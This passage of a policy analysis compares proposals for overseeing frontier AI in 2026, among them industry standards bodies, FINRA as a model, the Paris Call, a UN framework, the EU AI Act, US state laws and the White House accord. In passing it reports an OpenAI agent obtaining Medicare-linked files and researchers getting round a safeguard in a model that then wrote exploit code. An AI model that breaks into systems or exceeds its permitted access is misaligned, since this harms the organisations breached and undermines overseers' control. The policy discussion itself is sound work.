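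The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan within a day. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked in June for a stronger body, a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, said that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator like the one Hassabis wanted.

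A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up a standards body without federal oversight, according to a report that Stan (2026) relays in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed that the three companies had already been talking for some time, and OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. As of late September, the companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

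### What a copy of FINRA would lack

Both versions take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act. Firms that trade securities for the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and the Act requires nearly all of them to join FINRA too. A firm that must join cannot resign over FINRA's rules and carry on trading for the public.

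FINRA can carry out each of the five steps. It writes rules for its more than 3,000 members. It can demand documents and testimony, and it can bar from the industry anyone who refuses to answer. Its staff examine firms and search trading data for signs of manipulation. Its hearing panels decide disputed cases, and it can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Between 2021 and 2024 its fines came to very roughly $50 million to $100 million a year, and it typically bars a couple of hundred people a year. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and ordered the company to pay customers about $13 million.

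The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. That supervision also protects FINRA in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not expel a firm without government review.

Membership of the Standards Authority would be voluntary, and no public regulator would oversee it. If Larkfield were a member and refused the test, the authority could expel it and announce the reason. Larkfield would then stop paying the membership fee and could still release the model on schedule. Some customers and insurers might object, and Hassabis expects companies to want to take part because the "frontier" label carries prestige. The chemical industry's experience is discouraging, though, because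 members of its early voluntary programme improved no faster than other firms.

The founders could give the authority some enforcement power by contract. Each member might deposit a large sum that it would lose if it refused a test, or agree in advance to let the authority publish its findings. A court could enforce those terms against a member but not against a developer that never signed.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international banking standards worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. He also warns that a process limited to the companies could give governments an excuse to do little. Graham Steele reaches a similar conclusion in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). He sees a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but thinks they cannot replace public oversight.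 FINRA has missed large frauds despite its statutory backing. In 2009, a committee of its board reported that several sources had given FINRA credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his Ponzi scheme collapsed.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory rules and describes industry standards as an addition to them that companies can start on immediately. This is a reasonable case for a voluntary body, which could develop tests and train assessors while legislators debate. A later law could then make its standards compulsory. But the body could also delay that law if companies describe it as proof that they already regulate themselves.

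### Would competition law allow it?

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, AFP reported. He objected to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, a concern that Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission shares. Gomez did not object to guardrails themselves, and his company later signed an international safety pledge.

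American competition law usually allows rivals to agree on how to test their products. It is much stricter about agreements to shut out a competitor or to sell less. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. The exchange had legal duties to regulate its members, but nothing in securities law justified treating an outsider that way. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

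These cases suggest that the Standards Authority could publish test methods with little legal risk, provided that it did not design them to exclude rivals. It would take a bigger risk if its members agreed to stop supplying Larkfield with computing power. Penalties like this, which would give a private body real force, are the most likely to break competition law. An agreement to slow development would also be risky, because competitors would be jointly delaying their products. This is a practical concern because OpenAI wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

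Congress could solve much of this by authorising the body and placing it under a public regulator, as it did with FINRA. Without a statute, the companies could reduce the risk by admitting any developer, publishing their criteria and allowing appeals. Each cloud company could also decide for itself how to respond to a failed test, which is legally safer but makes the penalty less dependable.

### OpenAI's international and American plans

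In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a more international body, a forum led by the United States with government representatives and independent experts. It would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

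A country that broke the rules could therefore lose access to the technology. Countries that build no frontier models would be under the most pressure to comply, especially if their hospitals and banks had come to depend on American models. The threat would matter much less to China, and free Chinese models weaken it for everyone else. It also does nothing about an American laboratory that breaks the rules, because the laboratory already has the technology.

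OpenAI's plans for the United States also do not include a veto over releases. Its policy blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing. But Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a passage saying that CAISI should recommend precautions and should not "approve or block deployments". Under this plan, Larkfield would have to submit its model for evaluation but could then release it whatever the result, unless another law prevented it.

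OpenAI is more specific about incidents. Lehane wants developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models have circumvented, if the model then gained significant access to protected systems or confidential information. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, of 21 September, OpenAI asks for assessment disclosures, but these would not settle which models are too dangerous to release.

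### What leaders and scientists have asked for

The call by Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, Alexander Stubb of Finland and other leaders goes further towards an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, up from an initial 22 signatories, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

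A duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold could spare governments an argument about whether to meet. They would first have to agree on the threshold, and there is still no accepted unit for measuring dangerous capability. The call also contains no penalty. Its signatories ask UN members only to "explore" creating the institution, so it is better seen as support for negotiations than as a design for one.

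The scientists' letter of 13 October calls for oversight of containment and incident reporting. Such oversight does not require a capability threshold, but a new international body would still need governments to give it access to developers' logs and to act on its findings.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November differs from these appeals because developers signed it alongside governments. The first signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised, among other things, to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the signatories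 also plan to publish non-sensitive results in a common format.

Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the pledge. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. In November it was unclear who would enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge lacks enforcement power.

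dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that on 23 November President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders among the signatories and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets. Such a rule could have considerable force if the whole European Union adopted it. But the EU had no official representative at the Paris talks, and France cannot set the conditions of the single market alone.

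Macron was speaking by video to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Guterres wanted it backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

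The framework could still help countries that cannot respond to an incident today. A developer's warning is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. According to figures Gill cited, the poorest countries have six incident response teams between them, while rich countries have 500.

### Where governments can already act

The European Union has the broadest powers of any authority over frontier models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

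A developer that breaks these rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers all five steps, but only for companies that put models on the European market. A model that a laboratory in California uses only internally can fall outside the Act. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

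Australian ministers announced their planned market rule on 10 November after an investigation into an OpenAI agent that had obtained files linked to an old Medicare data portal. The incident happened in June but became public only in late September, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, and the government called the disclosure inadequate. The planned duties include publishing a safety framework. The government has released no draft law or starting date, Piper Alderman notes, and it has not said whether it would limit how officials use information from incident reports.

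US states have passed AI laws ahead of Congress. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November, describes laws in four states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has focused on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

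California's law sets modest penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly, so a break-in by an AI agent may not count if nobody was injured. Illinois's audits could produce better evidence, depending on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors can see.

The federal government acted much faster with its directive to Anthropic in June 2026. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had got around a safeguard in Fable 5. Anthropic said they did this by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same,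 but it still had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days.

When the order came, Anthropic had failed no published test and had no set procedure for getting its models back. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company it found inconvenient. Hassabis's plan would make such decisions more predictable by testing models against a published protocol, but the government could still act outside that protocol.

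### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

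The companies met officials on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should ensure that models do not get into other computer systems in unexpected ways.

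Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. It will be harder to tell whether the audit is any good, because each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform there. A committee of the company's own board also reviews the results. If the auditor finds that containment does not work, the accord gives no regulator legal power to intervene. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

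The US government's other voluntary arrangement is less open. In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August. Companies had not seen the framework's details before officials briefed them in August, and the White House would not say whether it would publish those details, according to Semafor's *white house silent on public release of its ai framework*. Unless they are published, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has followed the framework.

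Congress has several stricter proposals before it, but none had become law by late November. The most demanding comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat. Under her plan, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which would give them a strong reason to ask questions before signing. But the plan is still a framework rather than a bill, and it does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

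### Washington, Beijing and the UN

The Trump administration has opposed giving an international body authority over AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific.

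However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, and the United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. It seems willing to discuss risks and accept voluntary commitments, but it has shown no sign of letting foreign inspectors judge American laboratories.

China presents itself as a supporter of international cooperation, with an emphasis on access. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by 140 countries, that called for helping poorer countries use AI. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. These initiatives appeal to governments that fear exclusion from the technology, but they don't give outsiders a right to inspect Chinese developers.

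The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered the other a way to check that promise.

UN members disagree about what the main problem with AI is. In November 2026 one of the General Assembly's committees adopted a Russian resolution against letting a handful of companies and states monopolise AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, presented the resolution as a defence of countries that want to develop AI without foreign dictates. It excludes military uses and, like other General Assembly resolutions of its kind, does not bind states. The close vote suggests that a standards body would struggle to win broad support if poorer countries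 saw it as a way to protect the AI leaders' advantage. Hassabis's board would have seats for industry, the US government and open-source developers, but none for countries that only use the models.

Agreement is more likely on narrower matters. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Altman asked for rapid incident reporting, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

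There is also a case for creating no new body. Hacking, negligence and fraud are already unlawful, so a hospital could sue a developer whose agent broke into its network. New institutions take years to build and could burden small companies without stopping a reckless large one. But a near miss inside a laboratory has no victim to bring a case. Hacking laws also commonly require intent, which prosecutors may struggle to prove if an agent did something its developer never asked for. The Australian review recommended considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct, which suggests doubt about whether existing offences were enough.

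The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal and status | Rule | Access | Detection | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body (July, not adopted by Washington) | Tests for dangerous abilities | Voluntary at first, later compulsory | Tests before release | Pass or fail | In the second stage, no release in the US |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (launch planned by early 2027) | Standards for tests, incidents and auditors | With members' consent | Tests and certified auditors | Not settled | Not settled, and no statute |
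| Altman's forum (July, an idea) | Accepted standards | Unclear | Expert analysis | Unclear | Loss of access to the technology |
| OpenAI's US blueprint (not law) | Compulsory evaluation | Through CAISI | CAISI's tests | Recommendations | CAISI could not block a release |
| Leaders' call (32 states and the European Commission by late November) | Standards from a future institution | Enough for evaluators to assess risks | Testing and verification | States meet when a model crosses a threshold | None |
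| Scientists' letter (13 October) | Containment and incident reporting | Independent oversight | Supervision and reports | By a new international body | Would depend on governments |
| Paris Call (18 national leaders by 23 November) | Common standards and shutdowns | Some independent testing | Tests and early warnings | No body named | None yet, though Macron wants to link it to market access |
| UN framework (proposed 23 November) | Principles still to be negotiated | Left to countries | Left to countries | Independent oversight, undefined | None |
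| White House accord (signed 29 September) | Minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Through an auditor the company hires | Internal team and auditor | Company's board committee | None in law |
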